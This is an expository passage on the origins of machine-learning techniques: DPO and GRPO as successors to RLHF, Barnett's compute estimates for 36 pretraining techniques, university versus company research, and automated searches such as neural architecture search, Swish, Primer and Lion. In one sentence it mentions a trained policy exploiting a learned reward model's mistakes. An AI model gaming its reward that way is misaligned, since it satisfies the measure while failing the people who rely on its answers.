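Reinforcement learning's share of the improvement is less certain. About 73% of the time, labelers chose InstructGPT over a model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers, but OpenAI didn't test spending the same money on more example answers. Christiano believes that training ChatGPT only to imitate good dialogues would have made it about as successful.

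### Successors

Researchers at Stanford removed the reward model in 2023. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), begins with a formula that Ziegler and colleagues had already used. With the penalty described above, the best possible policy is

π(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where y is an answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives r(y) = β × log(π(y) / ρ(y)) + β × log Z, and Z is the same for all answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out:

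P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), with d = β × log(π(A) / ρ(A)) − β × log(π(B) / ρ(B))

Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Like AdamW, DPO came from close study of formulas already in use, and experiments then showed that it was practical. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two variants that soon followed. Identity policy optimization drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization only needs each answer to be labeled good or bad.

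InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that training can reinforce answers that do better than expected. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO), published in February 2024, saves memory and computation by removing this network. It generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first answer counts as +1.73 and the others as −0.58 each. GRPO is a recombination, because comparing an action with an average was an old idea in reinforcement learning. It is also part of a multiple discovery, because researchers at Cohere proposed a similar method in the same month.

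GRPO became widely known through work that used little human feedback. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model it had trained with GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The Allen Institute for AI had named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" two months earlier. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because a policy can exploit their mistakes, the problem Stiennon and colleagues had measured in 2020.

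Tone, tact and the quality of an essay can't be checked automatically the way a maths answer can, so developers still train on preferences. DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, using GRPO, with automatic checks for reasoning tasks and a model that graded answers against written criteria for general tasks. This combination seems typical in 2026, though the largest American companies publish few details. AI systems now make many of the judgements contractors used to make, but people still write many of the criteria.

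### Would a search have found it?

A search needs a score, and the standard scores of the time often pointed away from RLHF. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Ziegler and colleagues compared three ways of training a model, all starting from GPT-2:

| Training | ROUGE, Reddit posts | ROUGE, news | Labelers who preferred "feedback only" (Reddit / news) |
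|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 11.9 | 31.1 | 97% / 80% |
| Imitation, then human feedback | 12.5 | 31.6 | 80% / 74% |
| Human feedback only | 11.2 | 28.7 | – |

A search for the highest ROUGE score would have kept human feedback as a final training step but discarded the model that labelers liked best. The labelers were not a reliable guide either, because they tended to prefer copied sentences. The model they liked best was the most accurate, though, with 26 of 30 Reddit summaries free of unsupported statements, compared with 8 for imitation alone. By 2020, ROUGE matched human judgments of summaries from models trained with feedback only about half the time, no better than chance.

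The conflict was clearer for InstructGPT. RLHF at first lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. A program that kept only changes that raised those scores would have rejected this first version, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. They also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public benchmark tasks, as such a program might have done. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of each resulting model almost 80% of the time. Such benchmarks mostly test classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

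An automated search could have found RLHF if it had scored each new model by the share of people who preferred its answers. But someone would first have had to decide that this was worth measuring, pay for the judgements and make sure they were reliable, which was most of the work of inventing RLHF. Automated searches have since found new reinforcement learning rules, but people specified the rewards.

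RLHF therefore belongs near the insight end of the scale, although the insight was mainly in choosing the problem, a kind of judgement that Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of research taste leaves out. Christiano had a reason to pursue RLHF two years before the first results, and he and his colleagues needed few new components. Making the method useful then took five years of engineering and labelling, including a failed prototype and a model that learned to copy.

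Choosing the problem early may still have mattered less than it seems. Florian Böhm and colleagues independently trained a summarisation model on human ratings in 2019, though the 2017 paper had already shown that the general approach worked. Christiano thinks that someone would certainly have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. A critic replied to his post that between GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, the only other lab focused on capabilities to build its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. That is some evidence of a head start, but probably of no more than a few years. Companies were about to sell language models to the public, and they would soon have learned from customers' complaints that benchmark scores were missing something.

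## Universities, companies and the compute behind 36 techniques

The techniques described so far are famous, so they may not be typical. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, took a more systematic sample of 36 techniques behind two large language models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He labeled 29 of them as coming from companies and seven from universities, and estimated how much compute the experiments behind each one used.

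### How Barnett compiled the list

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow the invention of new techniques. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best openly available models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. He also covered three earlier models they build on. His list of techniques covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so it excludes RLHF.

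For each technique, Barnett added up the FLOP for every model trained for the original paper, including ablations. He also looked for the combined peak speed of the chips used, and found it for 23 of the 36 techniques. The table below gives nine examples, with chip speed in H100s, each of which Barnett counts as 1,000 trillion operations per second.

| Technique | What it does | Sector | FLOP | Speed in H100s | Authors |
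|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits rare words into common fragments | University | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 3 |
| Transformer (2017) | Replaces recurrence with self-attention | Company | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 | 8 |
| AdamW (2017) | Corrects weight decay in Adam | University | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | 2 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides the optimizer's stored numbers among chips | Company | negligible | 50 | 4 |
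| RMSNorm (2019) | Simplifies layer normalisation | University | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | 2 |
| SwiGLU (2020) | Adds a gate to the ordinary layers | Company | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 | 1 |
| Rotary embeddings (2021) | Mark word order by rotating queries and keys | Company | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | 6 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes exact attention with less memory traffic | University | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 5 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | Company | 3.9 × 10²³ | unknown | 5 |

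### Doubtful labels and missing techniques

Barnett assigns each technique to a single sector, which doesn't work well for joint research. LLM.int8(), a method for running large models with less precise numbers, counts as a company technique, although its lead author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Finishing pretraining on high-quality data counts as academic, although the large team behind that paper included researchers from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. Matei Zaharia, a professor who also co-founded the company Databricks, co-wrote the papers for one company technique and one academic technique. Fill-in-the-middle training and multi-token prediction each appear twice, because DeepSeek tested or adapted methods from elsewhere. Even with all of this corrected, universities would account for far fewer of the techniques than companies.

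Developers also tend to use and cite their own work. DeepSeek invented or validated five of the 17 techniques that Barnett lists for its model, and Meta's researchers developed four of those listed for Llama 3. Without these nine techniques, the universities' share rises from 19% to 26%.

The list omits the older papers that introduced residual connections, attention and the Adam optimizer, probably because developers now take them for granted. Both models use residual connections and versions of the other two. Adding these three techniques would give universities nine of 39, or ten if Schmidhuber's Swiss lab, rather than Microsoft, gets the credit for residual connections.

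Universities produced four of the ten techniques from before 2020, but only three of the 26 since then. Without the nine home-grown techniques, the figures are four of nine and three of 18, so developers' preference for their own work doesn't explain the drop. The numbers are small, though, and a count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor improvement in dividing work among chips.

### What the experiments cost

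The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. One H100 running at peak speed could do the same amount of computation in 11 hours. Three years later, OpenAI used almost 8,000 times as much compute to train GPT-3.

A quarter of the techniques needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these, like ZeRO, produce the same mathematical result as an older method but use less memory or waste less time. Researchers could therefore run a few training steps to measure the speed, without training a whole model to show that it would learn equally well. Even those few steps could require many chips. Tests of PTD-P, which combines three ways of splitting a model's training, used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

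Barnett found that about half of the techniques would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. The second result is less certain because the hardware is known for only 23 techniques, 14 of which needed no more than eight H100s. Of the 13 techniques with unknown hardware, 12 used more than 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the missing data are mostly for techniques that used a lot of compute.

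Even so, a university could have run many of these experiments. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. If the four GPUs were H100s, they would match or exceed the hardware used for 12 of the 23 techniques. At peak speed, they could do about 10²² FLOP in a month, several times what the published experiments on the Transformer, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings needed. The experiments on multi-token prediction would take them three years.

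Compute therefore can't fully explain why company researchers invented the Transformer, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings. Companies had also hired many of the people who might have invented them elsewhere. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which MIT IDE introduces in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Companies also ran into certain problems first, as Google did with slow recurrent networks.

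### What the estimates leave out

Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that researchers published. They omit failed runs, early exploration and the earlier work each technique depended on. The figure for the Transformer excludes Parmar's unpublished variants, the experiments at Google that gave Uszkoreit his reason to drop recurrence, and the later tests that showed how well the architecture works at much larger scales.

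If the unpublished experiments took ten times as much compute as the published ones, the Transformer would have taken 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, still only five days on one H100. Multi-token prediction would have taken 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or seven weeks on 1,000 H100s. Omitting the unpublished experiments therefore matters little for the techniques that needed the least compute, but a great deal for those that needed the most. Nobody has published the real ratio, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find it.

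His figures are a lower limit on the compute the inventors used, but they may have needed less. Researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones earlier or used their chips for longer. They might also have looked for different techniques.

### Rising requirements

Among the techniques that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold a year. The computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on compute for each technique must have nearly doubled every year.

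If both trends continue, the median technique of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. That would be far beyond a university group's resources, but 10 to 100 times less compute than developers used to train the largest models of 2025.

The trend may partly reflect how techniques got onto the list. An older technique had years to prove itself in other developers' models before Meta or DeepSeek adopted it. A technique from 2024 could enter a model that same year only if the developers were already confident in it, usually because someone had tested it at large scale. Seven of the eight techniques from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek. Techniques that small groups developed with little compute may have been just as common that year but not yet widely adopted.

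### Who builds, who publishes and who gets cited

Broader studies of universities and companies reach different answers depending on what they count. Companies clearly lead in building models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Companies, alone or with universities, had the best result on leading benchmarks 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, using data from February 2026, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, five were joint work between companies and universities, and universities alone built one.

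Universities still published most AI research in 2024, accounting for 68% of publications compared with 11.5% for companies, according to Stanford HAI.

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by company-only teams were 74% more likely than those by university-only teams to reach the top tenth by citations. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that papers by university authors alone had made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most-cited machine learning papers since 2010. Companies' leading papers were mostly joint work with universities.

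A company paper can be more likely to become highly cited even though universities produce most of the highly cited papers, because universities publish so much more. If universities publish six times as many papers as companies, and a company paper is 1.74 times as likely to become highly cited, universities still produce more than three highly cited papers for every one from a company.

Liang and colleagues also scored papers on novelty, measured by how unusual a combination of earlier work each paper cites. University papers were more novel, with a median score 2.8 times that of company papers in 2020. One high-scoring paper applied Bayesian neural networks to chest X-rays. Adam, which they give as an example of a highly cited paper, instead combined methods from within one field. Combinations of distant work score higher, but they may not be the ones that improve language models.

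### Where people train, invent and scale

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expresses a common view, that the foundations of generative AI came from universities and that companies now dominate the frontier. This is partly true, but it doesn't distinguish between where the inventors trained, where they had the idea, and who made it work at scale.

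Most inventors trained at universities, wherever they later worked. Liang and colleagues note that most industry research comes from scientists who began in academia. Stanford HAI found that 42% of the AI authors and inventors it tracked in the United States in 2025 had a PhD and another 34% had a master's degree.

Techniques were often invented in one place and scaled up in another. Attention and Adam began with university researchers, and companies later used them at scale. FlashAttention came mainly from Stanford before Meta and others adopted it. ResNet is a partial exception, because Microsoft's researchers both designed it and scaled it up.

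The Transformer was invented at a company, but Vaswani and Parmar had studied at the University of Southern California, and Aidan Gomez listed the University of Toronto as his affiliation. Counting techniques by employer therefore understates how much companies depend on universities. This dependence also means that a decline in university training might take years to reduce the number of company inventions.

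### How large the teams were

Small teams produced many of the techniques on Barnett's list. The median paper had six authors, according to his bibliography. Sixteen of the 36 papers had five or fewer, and 12 had more than ten. The only two with a single author were Noam Shazeer's paper on SwiGLU and Joel Lamy-Poirier's on a method for dividing a model's layers among chips.

Some people worked on more than one of the 36 techniques. Rico Sennrich worked on byte-pair encoding and RMSNorm, two of the seven university techniques. Shazeer worked on the Transformer and SwiGLU. Mohammad Shoeybi, Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA worked on three techniques for training on many chips. Their repeated contributions could reflect research taste, but they could also reflect good colleagues, early access to a problem or enough hardware to try more ideas.

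The number of authors is only a rough guide to the work involved. DeepSeek lists much of the company on some of its reports, even though a few people may have devised a particular technique. A short author list can omit engineers who maintained the computing cluster or wrote the software.

Studies of the wider field find that larger teams do somewhat better. Liang and colleagues found that papers with more authors received more citations and combined more unusual sources, even after they adjusted for seniority, year and field. They suggest that every co-author helps publicise a paper, which would raise its citations without improving the idea.

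Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two major machine learning conferences before deep learning took over in 2013. They ranked each paper by citations against others from the same conference and year. Each additional collaborator in a year was associated with a citation rank about 0.45 percentile points higher, but each additional earlier paper written with the average collaborator was associated with a rank about 3.5 points lower. Researchers who stayed close to their old topics after 2013 also lost influence, although they published more papers. These are correlations, and new collaborators may join a project because it is already promising.

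The 36 papers suggest that a handful of people is often enough to invent a technique, and that much larger teams are common when the work involves large training runs or complicated software. Neither study measures how many people it takes.

### What companies no longer publish

Barnett could compile his list only because Meta and DeepSeek had described their methods. Nobody can do the same for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has since become less open. Stanford University (2025) says that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025 among six companies ranked each year for transparency. DeepSeek still publishes detailed reports, so a newer version of the list would depend more heavily on Chinese companies.

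Other evidence supports this. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, 2026) reports that Andy Konwinski wants academics to publish more open research because frontier companies are publishing less. In a 2026 news report quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, Celina Zhao describes a study of private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and together they accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers in 2025.

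Companies' share of conference papers has also fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, and found that the share with a company author had dropped since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Secrecy is one possible reason. Another is that the conferences grew tenfold between 2014 and 2024, so companies could have published more papers and still lost share. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at top conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, but warns that companies were not necessarily doing less research.

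The fall in company-only papers among the 100 most cited is harder to explain by growth alone. Companies working without universities produced 19 of these papers in 2022 and six in 2024, while still building nearly all the notable models. Some company work moved into partnerships, since Google still contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. The rest of the fall is what one would expect if companies were withholding their most useful results.

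The papers that companies publish have become easier to check. Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018, papers with company authors have tended to document their experiments more fully than purely academic papers. The researchers suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, better documentation doesn't make the published techniques more representative of what companies have invented.

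Secrecy probably makes recent techniques look both more academic and cheaper to develop than they are. A technique that a company keeps secret isn't counted unless someone else publishes it. If a university group later finds and publishes it, the group gets the credit, and the cost of the company's experiments stays hidden. The record is a better guide to who invented what for the years from about 2017 to 2022, when companies published much more freely.

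## Techniques found by automated search and large trials

Barnett couldn't count the unpublished experiments behind the techniques on his list. Automated searches leave a better record, because a program proposes the candidates and scores each one. Since 2016 they have produced new architectures, optimizers and activation functions (the simple non-linear functions inside each layer). Researchers have also run large trials of one another's ideas, which give a rough estimate of how often a plausible idea works.

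### Neural architecture search

An automated search needs a search space (the set of candidates the program can express), a proposal rule that determines what the program tries next, and a score. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used such a search to look for a network to classify the small images in CIFAR-10. For each layer, the program chose from four heights, four widths and four counts for the filters, which are the small windows that a convolution slides across an image. This gives 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, before counting connections that skip layers.

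A small recurrent network, the controller, proposed each design as a sequence of choices. The program then trained a network with that design and used the cube of its accuracy on held-out pictures as a reward. If recent networks had all reached 90% accuracy (a reward of about 0.73) and a new one reached 92% (about 0.78), reinforcement learning made the controller slightly more likely to repeat the new network's choices.

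The controller tried 12,800 networks, training 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the search time as three to four weeks, which would be 46 to 61 years on a single GPU. The best network had an error of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% and 3.46% for two versions of DenseNet, a human design.

People contributed much of this result. Zoph and Le supplied the activation function, batch normalisation and the option of skipping layers. Removing the skip connections from one finished network raised its error from 5.50% to 7.97%. Letting the controller also set how far each filter moves at a time gave a worse error of 6.01%. The error fell to 4.47% after Zoph and Le grouped the layers into blocks of three and allowed image-shrinking layers at two fixed positions. It reached 3.65% only when they added 40 filters to every layer.

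They also searched for a recurrent cell, the calculation that a recurrent network repeats for each word. The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, all of which had a memory variable modelled on the LSTM's. The best one lowered perplexity on a small set of news text from 66.0 to 62.4. Google added it to TensorFlow, its machine learning software. The Transformer appeared the following year and soon replaced recurrent networks in most language models. The search could not have found the Transformer, because every candidate was recurrent.

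### Random search as a rival

Zoph and Le found in their own comparison that the controller did better than random choice. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random choice more fairly by stopping weak candidates early. Their method reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 56.4 on the news text, compared with published results of 2.89% and 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method. Another method, DARTS, still did better, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

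Random search can perform this well only if the space contains many good networks, so the people who designed the space deserve part of the credit. The record of these searches is also incomplete. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and none supplied everything needed to repeat its results exactly.

### Swish and SwiGLU

The standard activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for a better one by combining 25 functions of one input with 10 functions of two inputs. Joining two one-input functions with one two-input function gives 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 possibilities, few enough to test them all. Longer combinations give around 10¹², so they searched those with a controller like Zoph and Le's. They tested each candidate in a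 small ResNet.

The best function the search found was Swish, x × sigmoid(βx), where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If β is 1, an input of 2 becomes 1.76 and an input of −1 becomes −0.27. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another.

*Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes Swish as the first activation function found by automated search. But the search had little to add, since one of the 10 two-input functions it could use was already sigmoid(x₁) × x₂. Ramachandran and colleagues also acknowledged that, with β set to 1, Swish is identical to a function Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed for reinforcement learning.

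Language models use Swish because of a short trial run by a person. In 2017, Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit (GLU), which computes two numbers, a and b, from its input and outputs sigmoid(a) × b. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tried replacing the sigmoid with other functions, including Swish. The Swish version, called SwiGLU, outputs Swish(a) × b. If a is 2 and b is 3, the output is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3.

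Shazeer wrote that he had no explanation for why the GLU variants worked and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU still became the most widely used variant in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) says the theoretical reasons for the variants' success are still poorly understood.

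Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested these units in a Transformer with 223 million weights. Lower loss is better.

| Function | Gated? | Final loss |
|---|---|---:|
| ReLU | No | 1.838 |
| Swish | No | 1.847 |
| Sigmoid (GLU) | Yes | 1.814 |
| ReLU (ReGLU) | Yes | 1.803 |
| None (LiGLU) | Yes | 1.798 |
| GELU (GeGLU) | Yes | 1.792 |
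| Swish (SwiGLU) | Yes | 1.789 |

Swish alone did slightly worse than ReLU. A gate without an activation function achieved about four fifths of SwiGLU's improvement, and GELU, a human design, did almost as well as Swish. Most of SwiGLU's benefit therefore comes from Dauphin's gate rather than the automated search that found Swish. Shazeer co-wrote this comparison, but developers later adopted SwiGLU in their own software, which is more independent evidence that it works.

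SwiGLU also shows that finding a technique in a few trials doesn't prove insight. Shazeer needed only a few because gates had a long record of success, going back to the LSTM, and all five gated units in the table beat ReLU. He chose a good family of units to test without having a specific reason to expect the best one to beat the others.

### Searches that started from human designs

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) used automated search for only part of its design. A program searched for a small image network with high accuracy and low computation, combining building blocks that people had invented. It used the same search space as MnasNet, an earlier search that had sampled about 8,000 networks. The resulting network reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for a 50-layer ResNet that needed 11 times as much computation.

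Tan and Le enlarged this network using a rule they devised. Each step multiplies the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15. Computation grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so each step nearly doubles it (1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.92). The largest version matched the best previous accuracy, 84.3%, with 8.4 times fewer weights. EfficientNet became popular for image recognition, but the same rule also improved hand-designed networks, so the search doesn't explain all of its success.

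*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search, in which a program typically keeps a population of candidates, repeatedly copies one of the better ones with a random change, and discards the oldest. The search started with copies of the Transformer. The resulting model reached 29.8 BLEU on English-to-German translation, a record at the time, and a smaller version matched the large Transformer's quality with 37.6% fewer weights.

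*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the search that found the Evolved Transformer at up to $150,000, and describes a method that did slightly better in three of four comparisons for about $1,250 per search. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a 2020 chatbot, but it didn't replace the original Transformer. Narang and colleagues retested it and found it slower than their ordinary Transformer and no better at translation (26.58 BLEU against 26.62).

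*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave its search more freedom. The search had to build attention out of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. In this space, 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer could not train for even five minutes, so the search again started from the Transformer. It tried about 25,000 candidates at an average of 1.1 hours each, or about three years in total on one TPU v2, a Google AI chip.

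The winning program contained many changes, including one that multiplied some numbers by −1.12 and had no effect. David So and colleagues ran ablations and recommended two of the changes. One squares the output of ReLU, so that 3 becomes 9 and −3 still becomes 0. The other mixes each query, key and value in the attention layers with those of the two preceding words.

With the full set of useful changes, a model with 500 million weights matched a standard Transformer using 4.2 times less compute. The reduction was threefold in a different set-up with 1.9 billion weights, and it generally grew with more training. NVIDIA later used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models. So and colleagues pointed out that squared ReLU is equivalent to Shazeer's ReGLU when the gate and the number it multiplies use the same weights. Squared ReLU is therefore simpler than ReGLU but close to something a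 person had already tested.

### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for an optimizer that started from AdamW and generated programs that could use 45 mathematical functions. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing because the rest duplicated earlier ones. Together, the runs took about 3,000 days of TPU v2 time.

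Many winners worked only on the small tasks that the search used as its score. In half of 50 runs, the best program began to do worse on a larger task early in the search, while its score was still rising. The team therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger. They simplified the one they chose, removing an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and other unnecessary steps, to get Lion:

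1. Find the direction: u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g), where g is the gradient and m is a running average of past gradients.
2. Move the weight by the learning rate times −u, with the same weight decay as AdamW.
3. Update the average: m becomes 0.99m + 0.01g.

If m is 0.2 and g is −1, then 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08, so u is +1 and the weight decreases, even though the latest gradient alone would increase it. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount. Lion saves memory by storing one average per weight, where Adam stores two.

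Lion raised accuracy on ImageNet by up to two percentage points, and in some image experiments it matched AdamW with a fifth of the compute. But for language, Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and saw no difference in perplexity, although the models trained with Lion did slightly better on later tests. Google used Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements, and MosaicML used it for MPT-7B, a 2023 language model. Most developers of large language models still chose AdamW.

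Lion also has a close precursor designed by people: Signum, the sign-based method that recovered most of Adam's advantage in Orvieto and Gower's tests. Lion would be the same as Signum if its two constants, 0.9 and 0.99, were equal, so the search's contribution was the use of two different values.

### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to start a search without human designs. It began with empty programs and 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, with no ready-made layers and no operation for computing a gradient. Good programs for even a trivial task could be as rare as one in 10¹², so the team made each test extremely fast. At the speeds they gave, five days on 100 to 1,000 processor cores would test about 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹² candidates.

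The search rediscovered two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent. On small images, it then found programs that beat such a network by using known techniques, such as rescaling gradients to a fixed size and averaging past weights. When the team started the search from an existing network and gave it little data, it added noise, much as dropout does.

None of these programs came into general use, though the project directly inspired the search for Lion. People still made important choices, such as dividing each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning, and selecting the tasks. Neural networks generated the data for the first experiment, which favoured programs that could imitate a neural network. Even so, the search rediscovered in days several ideas that had taken people decades to develop.

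### How often a published idea helps

Two large trials in 2015 looked for improvements on the LSTM. One of them, *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015), compared eight variants with the standard version on speech, handwriting and music. It tuned each variant separately, using 5,400 training runs and about 15 years of processor time in total. None was significantly better than the standard version. But seven of the eight removed or simplified part of the LSTM, so the result is better evidence that those parts were useful than that new ideas fail.

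Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An empirical exploration of recurrent network architectures*, evaluated more than 10,000 recurrent designs. On some tasks but not all, the best one beat both the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler alternative to the LSTM that Cho and colleagues had introduced in 2014. Jozefowicz and colleagues also found that a much smaller change, starting the LSTM's forget gate with a bias of 1, closed the gap between the LSTM and the GRU. Gers and colleagues had proposed similar starting values in 1999 to help the cells remember.

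Trials of changes to the Transformer give better estimates, because most of the changes were meant as improvements. Narang and colleagues published results for 51 variants. Fifteen ended with a lower loss than the ordinary Transformer, but only eight beat it by more than 0.02. Five of the eight were gated units, and the other three had two to five times as many weights as the ordinary Transformer. The eight successes therefore represent only about two separate ideas.

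One objection is that the team used the same settings for nearly every variant, and a good idea can fail with the wrong settings, as dropout did in 2004. To test this, they tried 25 configurations of one failed variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

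Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion weights. They first trained the unmodified model three times to measure random variation. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will appear to help, so they set a stricter threshold. Two changes passed, and five were significantly worse than the baseline. One of the two then failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, which sets small attention weights to zero, raised average accuracy on 12 tests by only 0.9 percentage points.

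Squared ReLU gained 0.5 points over a SwiGLU baseline, too little to pass the stricter threshold. All seven promising changes that the team tested in the larger model, including squared ReLU, were ahead of the baseline there. Some of them probably help a little. A few of the failures might work at a much larger scale, where their inventors had reported success.

The record for optimizers is similar. In 2021 Robin Schmidt and colleagues compared 15 popular optimizers on eight tasks and found no clear winner, with Adam still competitive. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned AdamW and its rivals for language models. Claimed speed-ups over AdamW had often been 1.4 to 2 times, but in these tests the speed-up from the best rivals, including Muon, fell from 1.4 times for models with 100 million weights to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

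In Narang's tests, 16% of changes to the Transformer clearly helped. Zhao's figure was 11%, or 5% after the test at larger scale. These results suggest that roughly 5% to 16% of published changes clearly help when someone else tries them. At 10%, a team would need to test ten changes on average to find one that helps. One run of Zhao's smaller model took about 16 hours on eight chips, so ten consecutive runs would take about a week.

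The rate for untested ideas must be lower, because inventors seldom publish ideas that fail. The rate for random programs is lower still. Chen and colleagues tested two million random optimizers on a task that took little compute, and none came close to AdamW. If the true hit rate were higher than about one in 670,000, the chance of finding no hits would have been less than 5%. The large gap between these rates reflects both human judgement and the experiments inventors ran before publishing.

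### Does search only refine known ideas?

Most of these results are refinements of known methods. Swish is a smoother ReLU, Primer is a modified Transformer, and Lion is Signum with an extra constant. But AutoML-Zero started from empty programs and reached gradient descent, which is more than a refinement. The search that found Lion also moved far from its starting point, AdamW, by dropping the division by past squared gradients. People already knew of gradient descent and Signum, so these examples show that search can make large changes, but not that it can make ones nobody has thought of.

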